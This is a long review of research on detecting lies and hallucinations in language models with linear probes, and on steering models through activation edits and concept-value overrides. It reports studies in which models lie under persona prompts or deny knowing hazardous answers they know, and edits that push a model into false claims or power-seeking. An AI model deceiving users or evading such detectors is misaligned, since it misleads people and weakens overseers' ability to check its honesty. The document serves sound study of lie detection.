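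In this version of the test, all the false answers follow a persona prompt and all the true ones follow "You are a helpful assistant," so the system prompt alone is enough to identify the label. For a harder test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and false answers after the persona prompt.

They also wrote three sets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

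- For likelihood, the prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer breaks this rule. Asked for 7 + 6, for example, the two replies are "(13)" and "[11]".

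The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for six of the earlier probes, described by their training data, and for a new one.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, PCA | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
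| Nearly the same instructions, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zou and colleagues' honesty direction (second row) performs fairly well when the persona prompt stays the same, while a logistic probe trained on almost the same pairs falls below chance. The logistic probe may have relied more heavily on the instruction. Both do badly on the likelihood test, where a probe trained on plain statements does much better. The two probes whose scores changed least between the first two columns were trained on data in which the system prompt didn't reveal the label.

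On the compliance test, all six earlier probes ranked the false but obedient answer above the true one most of the time. A simple change to the training data helps considerably. The new probe is trained on plain statements, negated statements, and questions with a system prompt that calls for the wrong answer. In those questions the obedient answer is false, so obedience no longer predicts the label.

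The perfect scores in the last row are expected, because the training data closely resemble the compliance test. The score of 0.98 under the same persona prompt is better evidence, because the personas are new to the probe. On the two Gemma models, the probe's scores on the persona tests never fell below 0.90. But other misleading cues probably remain. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.17 under the same persona prompt.

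No single detector can match the labels of both Ying and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues, because the two sets conflict. If a model is told to be dishonest but says something true, the reply counts as a lie under the first set and as honest under the second. The second is more useful for detecting hallucinations, because a false claim misinforms the user whatever role the model was playing.

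### Good ranking and no alarms

A detector that ranks new answers well can still misclassify them if its threshold was set on other data. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined this on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models produced. In its hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows.

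The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B was trained on honest and dishonest instructions. At layer 20, it scored an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials. The same kind of probe at the middle layer ranked them well, so performance depended heavily on the choice of layer. But the middle-layer probe flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

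A detector can still score lies higher than honest replies on new data but miss the lies because all the scores have shifted down together. Suppose the threshold is set at 3 because 1% of ordinary answers score above it. In the new dataset, honest replies might score around −2 and lies around 0. Nearly every lie then scores higher than nearly every honest reply, but no lie reaches the threshold.

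Setting the threshold on each dataset's own honest answers removes the effect of the shift, but it requires knowing which answers are honest. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors this way, allowing 1% false alarms, and still none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

A detector can also rank replies well by picking up on their wording. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They also scored 1,000 random directions on these replies to see what chance can produce. On Llama, middle-layer directions based on deceptive and honest personas did no better than the random ones.

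The next experiment looked for a direction in the hidden states that represents whether the model knows the answer. It used 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, each followed by the same denials of knowledge, which were lies after the first set and honest after the second. The difference between the average hidden states separated the lies from the honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. A text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so they also differ in other ways.

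Training on many domains had a more encouraging result in one test, where a supervised probe trained on all the other datasets averaged 0.915 on the held-out ones. That average excludes the denials of knowledge. Because the lies were new to the probe, this is better evidence of a shared signal than the joint probe of Ying and colleagues. However, a new kind of lie can still lack that signal, as the denials show.

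### Truth, or the answer the model prefers

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes and steering vectors for correctness, safety or bias mostly track the probability the model assigns to each answer, which often coincides with the intended concept.

A basin is the set of all continuations that give the same answer, much like a group of answers in semantic entropy, and its mass is their total probability. One hypothesis is that hidden states encode this mass along a direction that is the same for every question. If the model gives Canberra a mass of 0.7 and Sydney 0.2, the hidden state after "Canberra" should lie further along that direction than the one after "Sydney". When the model prefers a wrong answer, the hidden state after that answer should lie further along the direction than the one after the correct answer.

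A second direction should show, before the model answers, how concentrated its probability m(a) is across the possible answers. Yu and colleagues measure this by Σ m(a)², the chance that two sampled answers agree. On four base models, linear probes correctly identified which of two new questions had the higher concentration 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Semantic entropy probes do something similar, and the idea is not very controversial.

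Yu and colleagues trained probes to separate correct answers from wrong ones, using only questions where the correct answer had the higher mass for some probes and only questions where the wrong answer did for others. The first kind of probe picked the correct answer more often than a baseline that chooses the answer with the highest average token probability, and the second kind picked it less often. They also trained probes on pairs of *wrong* answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. These probes still tended to pick correct answers on new questions, and beat the same baseline on two datasets.

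Yu and colleagues found similar behaviour in a steering vector, which they built to favour correct answers and added to the activations of a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

These experiments don't clearly separate answer mass from belief. A belief in Ren and colleagues' sense is almost the same as an answer with high mass under neutral prompts, so when the wrong answer has the higher mass, the model may believe it. A probe that perfectly tracked the model's beliefs would then also reverse, in training and in use.

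The two accounts lead to different predictions when the prompt makes a false answer more probable without changing what the model knows. The likelihood test of von Klinski and colleagues approximates this condition. A direction that tracks probability under the current prompt should score near 0 on the test, but two of the earlier probes and the new one scored 1.00, and the version of the statement probe without a chat format scored 0.98. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, at least for probes trained on plain statements. Zou and colleagues' direction scored 0.59, so it may partly track probability.

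*PARALLAX*'s TruthfulQA results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. An answer's average token log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.51, and SAPLMA gave 0.75. However, token probability is an imperfect measure of mass because it depends on wording, and asking the model whether the answer is true already gave 0.68.

Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that these probes measure the probability the answer would have under a neutral prompt. This is plausible, but the objection then becomes a claim that probes track belief. A shared belief direction would still be useful for catching lies and reckless guesses, though it would miss errors that the model has learned as facts. A high score on questions the model mostly gets right would hide this weakness.

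### Where transfer worked

A separate model can detect some hallucinations without access to the model that generated the text. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) run an "observer" model on a source followed by a continuation. A logistic probe on the observer's hidden state at the final full stop predicts whether the source supports the last sentence.

The detector was tested on 1,000 examples each from two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and on 2,000 short stories called ContraTales. In ContraTales, the false ending contradicts the story, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. With Gemma-2 models as observers, the F1 scores were 0.99 and 0.97 on news. On the stories, the score was 0.75 with the nine-billion-parameter model and up to 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter model. If half the endings are false, flagging every ending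 would score 0.67, so the smaller model's result is modest.

A probe trained on one news collection lost little accuracy on the other, but the score of a detector based on how many words the continuation shares with the source fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

The task is easier than most of those above in that the evidence is in the text. The observer only has to notice that the summary disagrees with the article, and doesn't need to know outside facts such as the capital of Australia. This can't be the only reason for the success, because detectors failed to transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD, which also supply a source.

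The two news collections are also unusually similar. A version of GPT-4.1 wrote the faithful and hallucinated sentences for both, following the same instructions, which told it to add an invented detail to the hallucinated ones. A probe that detected these planted details, or the style that comes with them, would transfer just as well. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the scores. Transfer from planted errors to ones that models make naturally would be much stronger evidence.

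The probe's direction also affects what a model writes. O'Neill and colleagues added multiples of it to layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B at the start of a summary, and had GPT-4.1 judge 128 summaries at each strength. The hallucination rate was 86% with the strongest push towards hallucination and 35% with the strongest push away from it. But the strongest push away also made 84% of the summaries repetitive, compared with under 5% for the strongest push towards hallucination.

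A summary that repeats itself has fewer chances to include invented details, so part of the improvement may just come from worse writing. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring passages were full of repetition. The direction therefore seems to represent something like whether material is new or repeated, which overlaps with hallucination but isn't the same thing.

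### How to test a detector fairly

A fair test uses a dataset that was not used to train the detector's weights or to choose its layer, settings or threshold. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend this even for methods that train no classifier, because ReDeEP's settings failed on a new dataset. The test is still weak if the new dataset comes from the same generator and instructions as the old one. Ideally, the two should also differ in how their errors and labels were obtained.

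The answers should come from the model the detector will monitor, under the prompts it will be used with. Prewritten pairs still help show what a probe responds to, because they can hold the wording fixed, as with the identical denials, or make truth conflict with obedience or probability. A probe that scores 0.1 on such a set has learned something other than truth, even if it scores 0.95 elsewhere.

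The table that reports a detector's results should also report simple baselines, including one that uses only the answer's length, a text classifier given the question and answer without the reference, and one that uses only the task or the source of the example. Results for each task should accompany any overall score. A new and more complicated detector also needs to be compared with a well-tuned linear probe, and random directions show how high a score can be by chance. Dubanowska and colleagues also suggest checking whether the scores are logically consistent, so that the negation of a true statement is scored as false, and whether the detector can locate the error in an answer.

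Researchers should fix the threshold before they look at the test data, then report the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct answers wrongly flagged (the false alarm rate) on each new dataset. Setting the threshold takes many correct answers, because a threshold for 1% false alarms depends on a single answer if there are 100 and about ten if there are 1,000. If the false alarm rate on new data is 8% or zero instead, the detector needs recalibrating on that data, and the cost of using it should include the labels this requires.

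## How activations and concept values are edited to change behaviour

A detector can flag a false answer but can't correct it. Researchers can change what a model writes by editing its hidden states while it runs, usually by adding a vector to them, or by training small changes to its weights that have a similar effect. If the model has a built-in concept layer, they can also overwrite the value of a named concept.

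### Reading vectors, contrast vectors and LoRRA

Zou and colleagues describe three ways to push a hidden state towards a concept. The simplest is to add the reading vector, the direction that LAT finds from contrasting prompts, to the model's hidden states at chosen layers. This vector is fixed before the user asks anything, so it is the same for every question.

In one demonstration, a model asked for a fact about the world correctly said that Mount Everest is the highest mountain. After Zou and colleagues subtracted the honesty vector, it claimed that the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the vector to a model instructed to lie made it answer truthfully. They report that this worked in all cases, but don't say how many they tried.

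The contrast vector is different for each input. The model processes the same input under two prompts, here "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the contrast vector at layer l is the difference between the two hidden states:

v_l^c = R(M, l, x⁺) − R(M, l, x⁻)

R(M, l, x) is the hidden state of model M at layer l for the text x, and x⁺ and x⁻ are the input under the two prompts. Both contain the question being asked, so the vector can reflect how truthfulness changes the hidden state for that question.

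The layers have to be edited in order, starting with the earliest, because each edit changes the hidden states at later layers. After an edit at layer 10, for example, a contrast vector computed beforehand for layer 13 may no longer fit. Zou and colleagues therefore edit the earliest chosen layer, compute the contrast vector for the next one with that edit in place, and repeat this for the remaining layers. The method needs more than three times the usual computation, probably because the model has to process both prompts as well as the edited text.

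Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves this cost into training. It attaches LoRA adapters, the same kind of small trainable matrices that Obeso and colleagues added below their probes, to the model's attention weights. For each training text x, the target for the hidden state at layer l is

r_l^t = R(M, l, x) + α v_l^c + β v_l^r

where M is the original model, v_l^r is an optional reading vector, and α and β set the strength of each push. If the original hidden state is (3, 1), the contrast vector is (0.4, 0), α is 5 and β is 0, the target is (5, 1). Training reduces the distance between the adapted model's hidden states and these targets at the tokens of the response. The adapted model learns to produce the shifted states without seeing either of the contrasting prompts. The adapters can then be merged into the model's weights, so generating text costs no more than before.

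Training also takes little compute. For their honesty experiments, Zou and colleagues used 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, taken from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies. They set α to 5 and β to 0, so LoRRA's results in those experiments come from the contrast vectors alone.

### Adding, amplifying and projecting out

Once they have a vector v, researchers can combine it with a hidden state R in three ways:

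- Adding or subtracting: R′ = R ± v
- Sign-dependent adding: R′ = R + sign(R · v) v
- Projecting out: R′ = R − (R · v / ‖v‖²) v

The table applies them to the hidden states (3, 1) and (−3, 1), with v = (1, 0).

| Operation | (3, 1) becomes | (−3, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding v | (4, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Subtracting v | (2, 1) | (−4, 1) |
| Sign-dependent adding | (4, 1) | (−4, 1) |
| Projecting out v | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

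If the vector v points towards truthfulness, adding it makes both honest and dishonest states more truthful. Sign-dependent adding amplifies a state's existing tendency, so it would push a dishonest state further towards dishonesty.

Projecting out a direction v removes the hidden state's component along v, so a probe that reads this direction gives every state a score of zero. This is mainly useful for testing whether the model relies on v, since its performance should fall if it does. It doesn't make the hidden state more truthful.

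Projecting out and sign-dependent adding also depend on where the hidden states lie relative to zero, while plain addition shifts every state by the same amount. Zero is not necessarily a neutral score. If honest states typically score 10 along v and dishonest ones 6, projecting out moves both well outside the usual range, and sign-dependent adding treats them alike because both scores are positive.

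### Control results on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues tested these edits on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They used the standard method, which picks the answer whose text the model gives the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of questions that two sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat answered correctly. Activation addition, tested here in a modified form, is an earlier method that takes its vector from a single pair of prompts.

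| Edit | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The contrast vector did best on both models, with a gain of about 18 points on the larger one. LoRRA achieved about two thirds of that gain with almost no extra computation during use. The reading vector helped much less, which suggests that adapting the edit to each question matters a lot. On the 7B model, the reading vector beat activation addition by only 0.4 points, or about three of the 817 questions, so the two were effectively tied.

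Zou and colleagues report that telling the model to be truthful did not raise its score. The contrast vector uses the same kind of instruction, but it isolates the instruction's effect on the hidden states and adds that effect at many layers. With the contrast vector, the 13B model matches the best accuracy that LAT achieved by reading the hidden states (54.2%), but the 7B model remains well below LAT's 55% to 59%.

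These scores don't show what the edited models would write. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.20. If an edit changes these to 0.0001 and 0.0002, the question counts as correct, although the model would now almost never write either name. It might refuse, repeat itself or name another wrong city. In a long answer, an edit that improves one claim could also make another less accurate. To find out, researchers would have to check generated answers for accuracy, fluency and relevance to the question.

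Zou and colleagues have some evidence that LoRRA changes behaviour over longer sequences, though the effect was uneven and the evidence doesn't concern factual accuracy. They used LoRRA to control immorality and power-seeking in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games. Over 30 test games, steering the 7B model away from both tendencies lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward barely changed. Steering the 13B model towards both tendencies had almost no effect on its power score, which went from 105.4 to 105.5.

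### Activation addition and its relatives

Bartoszcze and colleagues note that several steering methods developed in parallel use the same formula, R′ = R + αv. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain v and where in the model they add it.

Activation addition, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs only two prompts and no training. It subtracts one prompt's hidden state from the other's at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by an "injection coefficient", and adds the result to that layer's input when the model processes new text. The coefficient and layer need tuning, and middle layers worked best. The version in the TruthfulQA table takes the difference at the last token, which Zou and colleagues found worked better than the original method.

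A vector from a single pair also contains whatever else differs between the two prompts. Contrastive activation addition reduces this noise by averaging the differences over many pairs, which gives a mean-difference direction. If the unwanted differences are independent from pair to pair, averaging 400 pairs shrinks them by a factor of 20, but differences common to all the pairs remain. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of pairs and adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas activation addition changes only the start of the text.

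*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) edits a much smaller part of the model. As the model generates each token, the method shifts the outputs of only the attention heads whose probes best predicted truthfulness. Researchers choose how many heads to edit and how far to shift their outputs. Editing fewer heads should disturb less of the model's other processing, but may have less effect.

Most of these methods use the same strength for every input, so they also steer answers that were already correct. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe others that set the strength while the model runs, for instance with a probe. Using a probe this way is the most direct way to combine detection with correction, though errors the probe misses would get little or no steering. Bartoszcze and colleagues also warn that vectors for different concepts can interfere with each other. They say that adding the vectors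 at different places in the model seems to work better than adding a combined vector at one place.

### Overriding a concept value

A built-in concept layer allows a different kind of edit. Instead of pushing a hidden state in some direction, a user replaces the value of a named concept. Sun and colleagues built a text-generating version of their CB-LLM from Llama-3-8B that works this way. Its last hidden state feeds two sets of units side by side: concept units, each trained to represent one named concept, and unsupervised units, which carry everything else the model needs to write text. A linear output layer combines them into a logit for each possible token y:

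logit(y) = Σ_j W_yj c_j + Σ_i U_yi u_i + b_y

Here c_j are the concept values, u_i are the unsupervised values, b_y is a bias, and W and U are the output layer's weights.

Overriding a concept's value changes the token logits through the weights W. Suppose the weight from the concept "sport" is 0.05 for the token "goal" and 0.01 for "bank". Raising "sport" from 0 to 100 adds 5 to the logit of "goal" and 1 to the logit of "bank", so the odds of "goal" relative to "bank" rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If the model then generates "goal", that word becomes part of its input, so the override also affects later words indirectly.

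Sun and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using each dataset's classes as the concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. The model wrote samples of 100 tokens without a prompt, with the target concept set to 100 and all the others to 0. The table gives the share of samples that a separately trained RoBERTa classifier assigned to the target class. Chance is the score expected if the model ignored the override and each class had the same number of samples.

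| Dataset | Chance | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

The overrides clearly work in the full version, which uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the unsupervised units. Sun and colleagues describe the results without this training as close to random. That is a fair description for the film reviews, but the scores on AG News and DBpedia are two to three times chance.

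The full version was somewhat less fluent on Yelp, where its perplexity, measured with an ordinary Llama-3-8B, was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for a model fine-tuned without a concept layer. On DBpedia the full version was slightly better, at 37.6 against 41.5. These differences are fairly small, since Sun and colleagues note that perplexity can reach about 500 for text that isn't fluent.

They also built a chatbot with two concepts for whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and two more for whether the reply should be harmless or toxic. It classified requests with 99.96% accuracy, and overriding the reply concepts produced the intended kind of reply 91% of the time. Classifying requests and controlling replies use different concepts, so the high detection accuracy does not explain why the overrides worked.

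All these tests measure topic, sentiment or tone, so they don't show that an override could make an answer more accurate. Raising the value of a concept such as "supported by source" might only make the model more likely to use phrases that often accompany supported claims, such as "according to the report", without supplying the missing fact.

The effect of overriding a concept value also depends on what information the value carries. In the version of CB-LLM that classifies text, Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced", and the classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model labelled 79% of these reviews as describing something as overpriced. That model may have mislabelled the other 21%, or the concept value may also have carried information about other complaints.

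### Information that bypasses the override

If a user sets "sport" to 100 while the unsupervised units still represent a business story, the text may remain about business, because the output layer adds both contributions. Training can make this more likely, because the unsupervised units can learn to represent the topic and leave the concept units with little influence on the text.

Adversarial training discourages the unsupervised units from encoding the concepts. A linear classifier is trained to predict the concept from these units, while the units are trained to make its predictions uniform across concepts. If no linear classifier can do better than uniform predictions, the units' average values must be the same for every concept. Their average contribution to any logit is then also the same for every concept, because the output layer is linear. The classifier used in training might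 still miss some concept information, so a good check would be to fit a new one to the finished model.

Steerling-8B, the language model from Madsen and colleagues, has two such paths, its unknown concepts and its residual. In the earlier invented example, the unknown concepts contributed 2 to the logit of "Sydney", the residual contributed 1.5, and the known concepts contributed 2.5. Setting every known concept to zero would still leave a logit of 3.5, which might be enough for the model to write "Sydney".

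Madsen and colleagues measure the share of the output that passes through concepts, known and unknown together, and report 0.876 for the model after its second stage of training. In the "Sydney" example, this share would be 4.5/6 = 0.75, although the named concepts contribute only 2.5 of the 6. A high value therefore means that the residual is small, but it doesn't establish that a user can control the output through named concepts.

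They limit the bypass with a penalty that discourages linear dependence between the known concepts and the other two parts. They also randomly drop parts of the residual during training so that the model learns not to rely on it. Removing the residual completely would raise the measure to 1, but they kept it because removing it reduced the model's capabilities too much in a smaller test.

Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling-8B by adding a concept's learned direction to the hidden states at several layers before the concept layer, rather than overwriting a value in the concept layer itself. The later layers can then adapt to the added direction, and all three parts of the final hidden state can change. This resembles activation addition, except that the model itself uses the direction to represent the concept.

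Suppressing a concept needs an extra step, because subtracting its direction also raises the logits of tokens that point the opposite way. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing", for example, made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The fix was to lower only the logits that the concept would otherwise raise.

Even with a concept layer, the model was hard to steer at first. After the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the model was steered toward them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such steering in training. In the second stage, they included short phases that added concept directions and rewarded the model for activating the concept and predicting words typical of it.

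A language model scored the generated text for 72 concepts, rating the presence of the concept and the quality of the writing from 0 to 2. The concept score rose from 1.07 at the end of the main run to 1.25 at the end of the second stage, and the quality score rose from 0.97 to 1.06. A smaller experiment suggests that the steering phases mainly helped quality, which was 1.14 with them and 0.99 without. The concept scores were nearly the same, at 1.24 and 1.21. Neither score measures accuracy, so a false sentence full of words typical of the concept could do well on both.

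## Whether better detection gives better correction

A direction that detects a concept well may barely change what the model writes when used to steer it. When researchers test the same directions for both purposes, some of the best detectors are among the worst at steering. Less evidence exists about correcting factual errors, and two recent studies that address it directly have weaknesses that make their negative results hard to interpret.

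### Four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment on a direction in a model's hidden states:

- Correlation: researchers check whether scores along the direction predict the concept.
- Manipulation: they push hidden states along the direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes.
- Termination: they remove the direction and check whether the model gets worse at a task that needs the concept. If it does, the direction is necessary.
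- Recovery: they remove the concept completely, put back only this direction, and check whether performance returns. If it does, the direction is sufficient.

An AUROC is a correlation result, so on its own it can't show that the model uses the direction.

Zou and colleagues used LLaMA-2-Chat 13B to run the first three tests on utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it. For correlation, they tested whether a direction could be used to identify the more pleasant of two scenarios. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off partway and had the model finish each one twice, pushing it once towards higher utility and once towards lower. They then used a sentiment classifier to determine which ending was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy.

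Logistic regression had the highest accuracy in the correlation test, but shifting the model's activations along its direction changed the text little or not at all. A direction computed from the difference between prompts did well in the correlation test and changed the text when activations were shifted along it, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in performance. PCA did well in all three tests, so Zou and colleagues made it the default in LAT.

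This result covers one concept in one model, and sentiment is only a rough measure of utility. But the same pattern has appeared elsewhere, including in Lee and colleagues' test on TruthfulQA, where the mean difference shifted accuracy and the logistic probe's weights hardly did.

### How a direction can predict without being used

The earlier example of noise correction shows one way a better detector can give a weaker correction. The mean difference between true and false answers was (2, 1), and the best detector was (0.5, 4), which relies mainly on the second entry because it is less noisy. Scaled to the same length as the mean difference, the detector is about (0.28, 2.22). Suppose the model's later layers use only the first entry. Adding the mean difference raises that entry by 2, while adding the scaled detector raises it by 0.28, about a seventh as much.

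The model may also store the same information in several places. If so, removing one copy changes nothing, even though a probe can decode that copy. This is plausible for truthfulness, since Lee and colleagues could still decode it from 100 random entries of the hidden state.

Editing a hidden state can't supply a fact the model never learned. When a model is asked who founded a museum, its hidden state might represent that the museum's name is unfamiliar, which is good evidence that the model is about to make up an answer. Erasing that representation won't produce the founder's name. An edit can bring out a fact the model has learned but isn't using, or make the model decline to answer.

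### Detection and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison. It tested methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers per model. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of which expressed it.

For detection, each method had to distinguish new passages containing the concept from passages without it, some of which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into the reply. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Ratings of 2, 2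 and 1 give 1.5.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, using half the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to score it. The table gives averages over the four layers, except that full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edits of hidden states) | n/a | 0.741 |
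| Full fine-tuning | n/a | 0.676 |
| LoRA | n/a | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The linear probe and the mean difference are tied in detection, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high in steering. Across the eight methods that both read and edit hidden states, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is about 0.29, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few methods.

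The two SAE rows are an even more direct test because they compare detectors of the same kind. When Wu and colleagues used the training passages to pick the feature that best detected each concept, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, is good at both detection and steering because it trains a single vector for both. During training, the vector's own detection scores set how strongly it is added to the hidden states, and the model has to produce text that contains the concept. The supervised steering vector, which is trained only to make such text more likely, came last, so training for steering doesn't guarantee success.

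The detection task is fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scored an AUROC of 0.914, so a high score may require little more than recognising vocabulary. The LAT result also probably understates what the method can do. Wu and colleagues paired hidden states at random from the passages and applied PCA to the differences, but they don't describe using a prompt that names the concept. Such a prompt made a large difference in Zou and colleagues' utility experiment.

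A high steering score means that the reply was fluent, relevant and included the concept, not that it was accurate. *AxBench* is therefore good evidence that better detection doesn't always bring better steering, but only indirect evidence about correcting hallucinations.

### Sparse features with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions of their features. They labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which it was active, then found the tag that this share best predicted. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

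With these labels, SAE steering of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* on several forums but scored below prompting. The method also worked at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop it.

Dropping the check for an effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen purely because their activity matched a tag steered fairly well. This counts against a complete separation between detection and steering.

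The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs, though. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they found a good feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards concepts fixed in advance. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so these concepts were probably easier for every method. LoRA might also have scored higher on them, but its score comes from the original concepts. The result changes the ranking because it shows that an SAE with well-chosen features can score much higher than 0.165 at steering, but it doesn't establish that SAEs match LoRA on the same task.

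### Correcting missed clinical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits can correct errors in medical triage. Each model had to say whether a patient message or case note contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had labelled 144 of the 400 cases as hazardous and 256 as benign. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct detected 65 of the hazardous cases (45%), and Steerling-8B detected 51 (35%).

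A logistic probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982 at its best layer. Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of getting the models to report the hazards they had missed:

- In Steerling-8B, they overwrote the values of 20 named concepts associated with hazards.
- In Qwen, they set 20 hazard-related features of an SAE to the average values they had in cases the model caught.
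- In Qwen's layer 22, they added the average hidden state of caught hazards minus that of missed ones, which they call activation patching.
- In layer 23, they added another vector of this kind and called it a truthfulness separator vector. It is a mean difference, not the trained vector of the same name from Park and colleagues.

The table shows how many misses each edit fixed and how many correct detections it broke. The Steerling figures cover only the hazards that one physician wrote for the study.

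| Model | Edit | Misses fixed | Detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B | Hazard concepts set to high observed values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B | Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen | SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen | Mean difference, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
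| Qwen | Mean difference, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen | Mean difference, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen | Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen | Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Editing the hazard concepts did no better than editing random ones (p = 0.84). Only the mean-difference vector fixed clearly more cases than it broke, and only at high strength. Strength 10 had no random control, but at strength 5 the layer-23 vector had a net gain of 10 cases, compared with a net loss of 6 for the random direction. The vector therefore seems to have a real effect, although it left three quarters of the misses uncorrected.

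Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards and fails to act on it. This conclusion depends on three assumptions, all of which have problems: that the probe measures the model's knowledge, that the scoring identifies real misses, and that each edit is a fair test of its method.

### What the clinical probe may have read

One physician wrote half of the study's cases, and the other half are real messages from patients in Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme. The physician's cases include 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A detector that flags every physician-written case and nothing else would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the benign cases, which gives an AUROC of (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 = 0.83.

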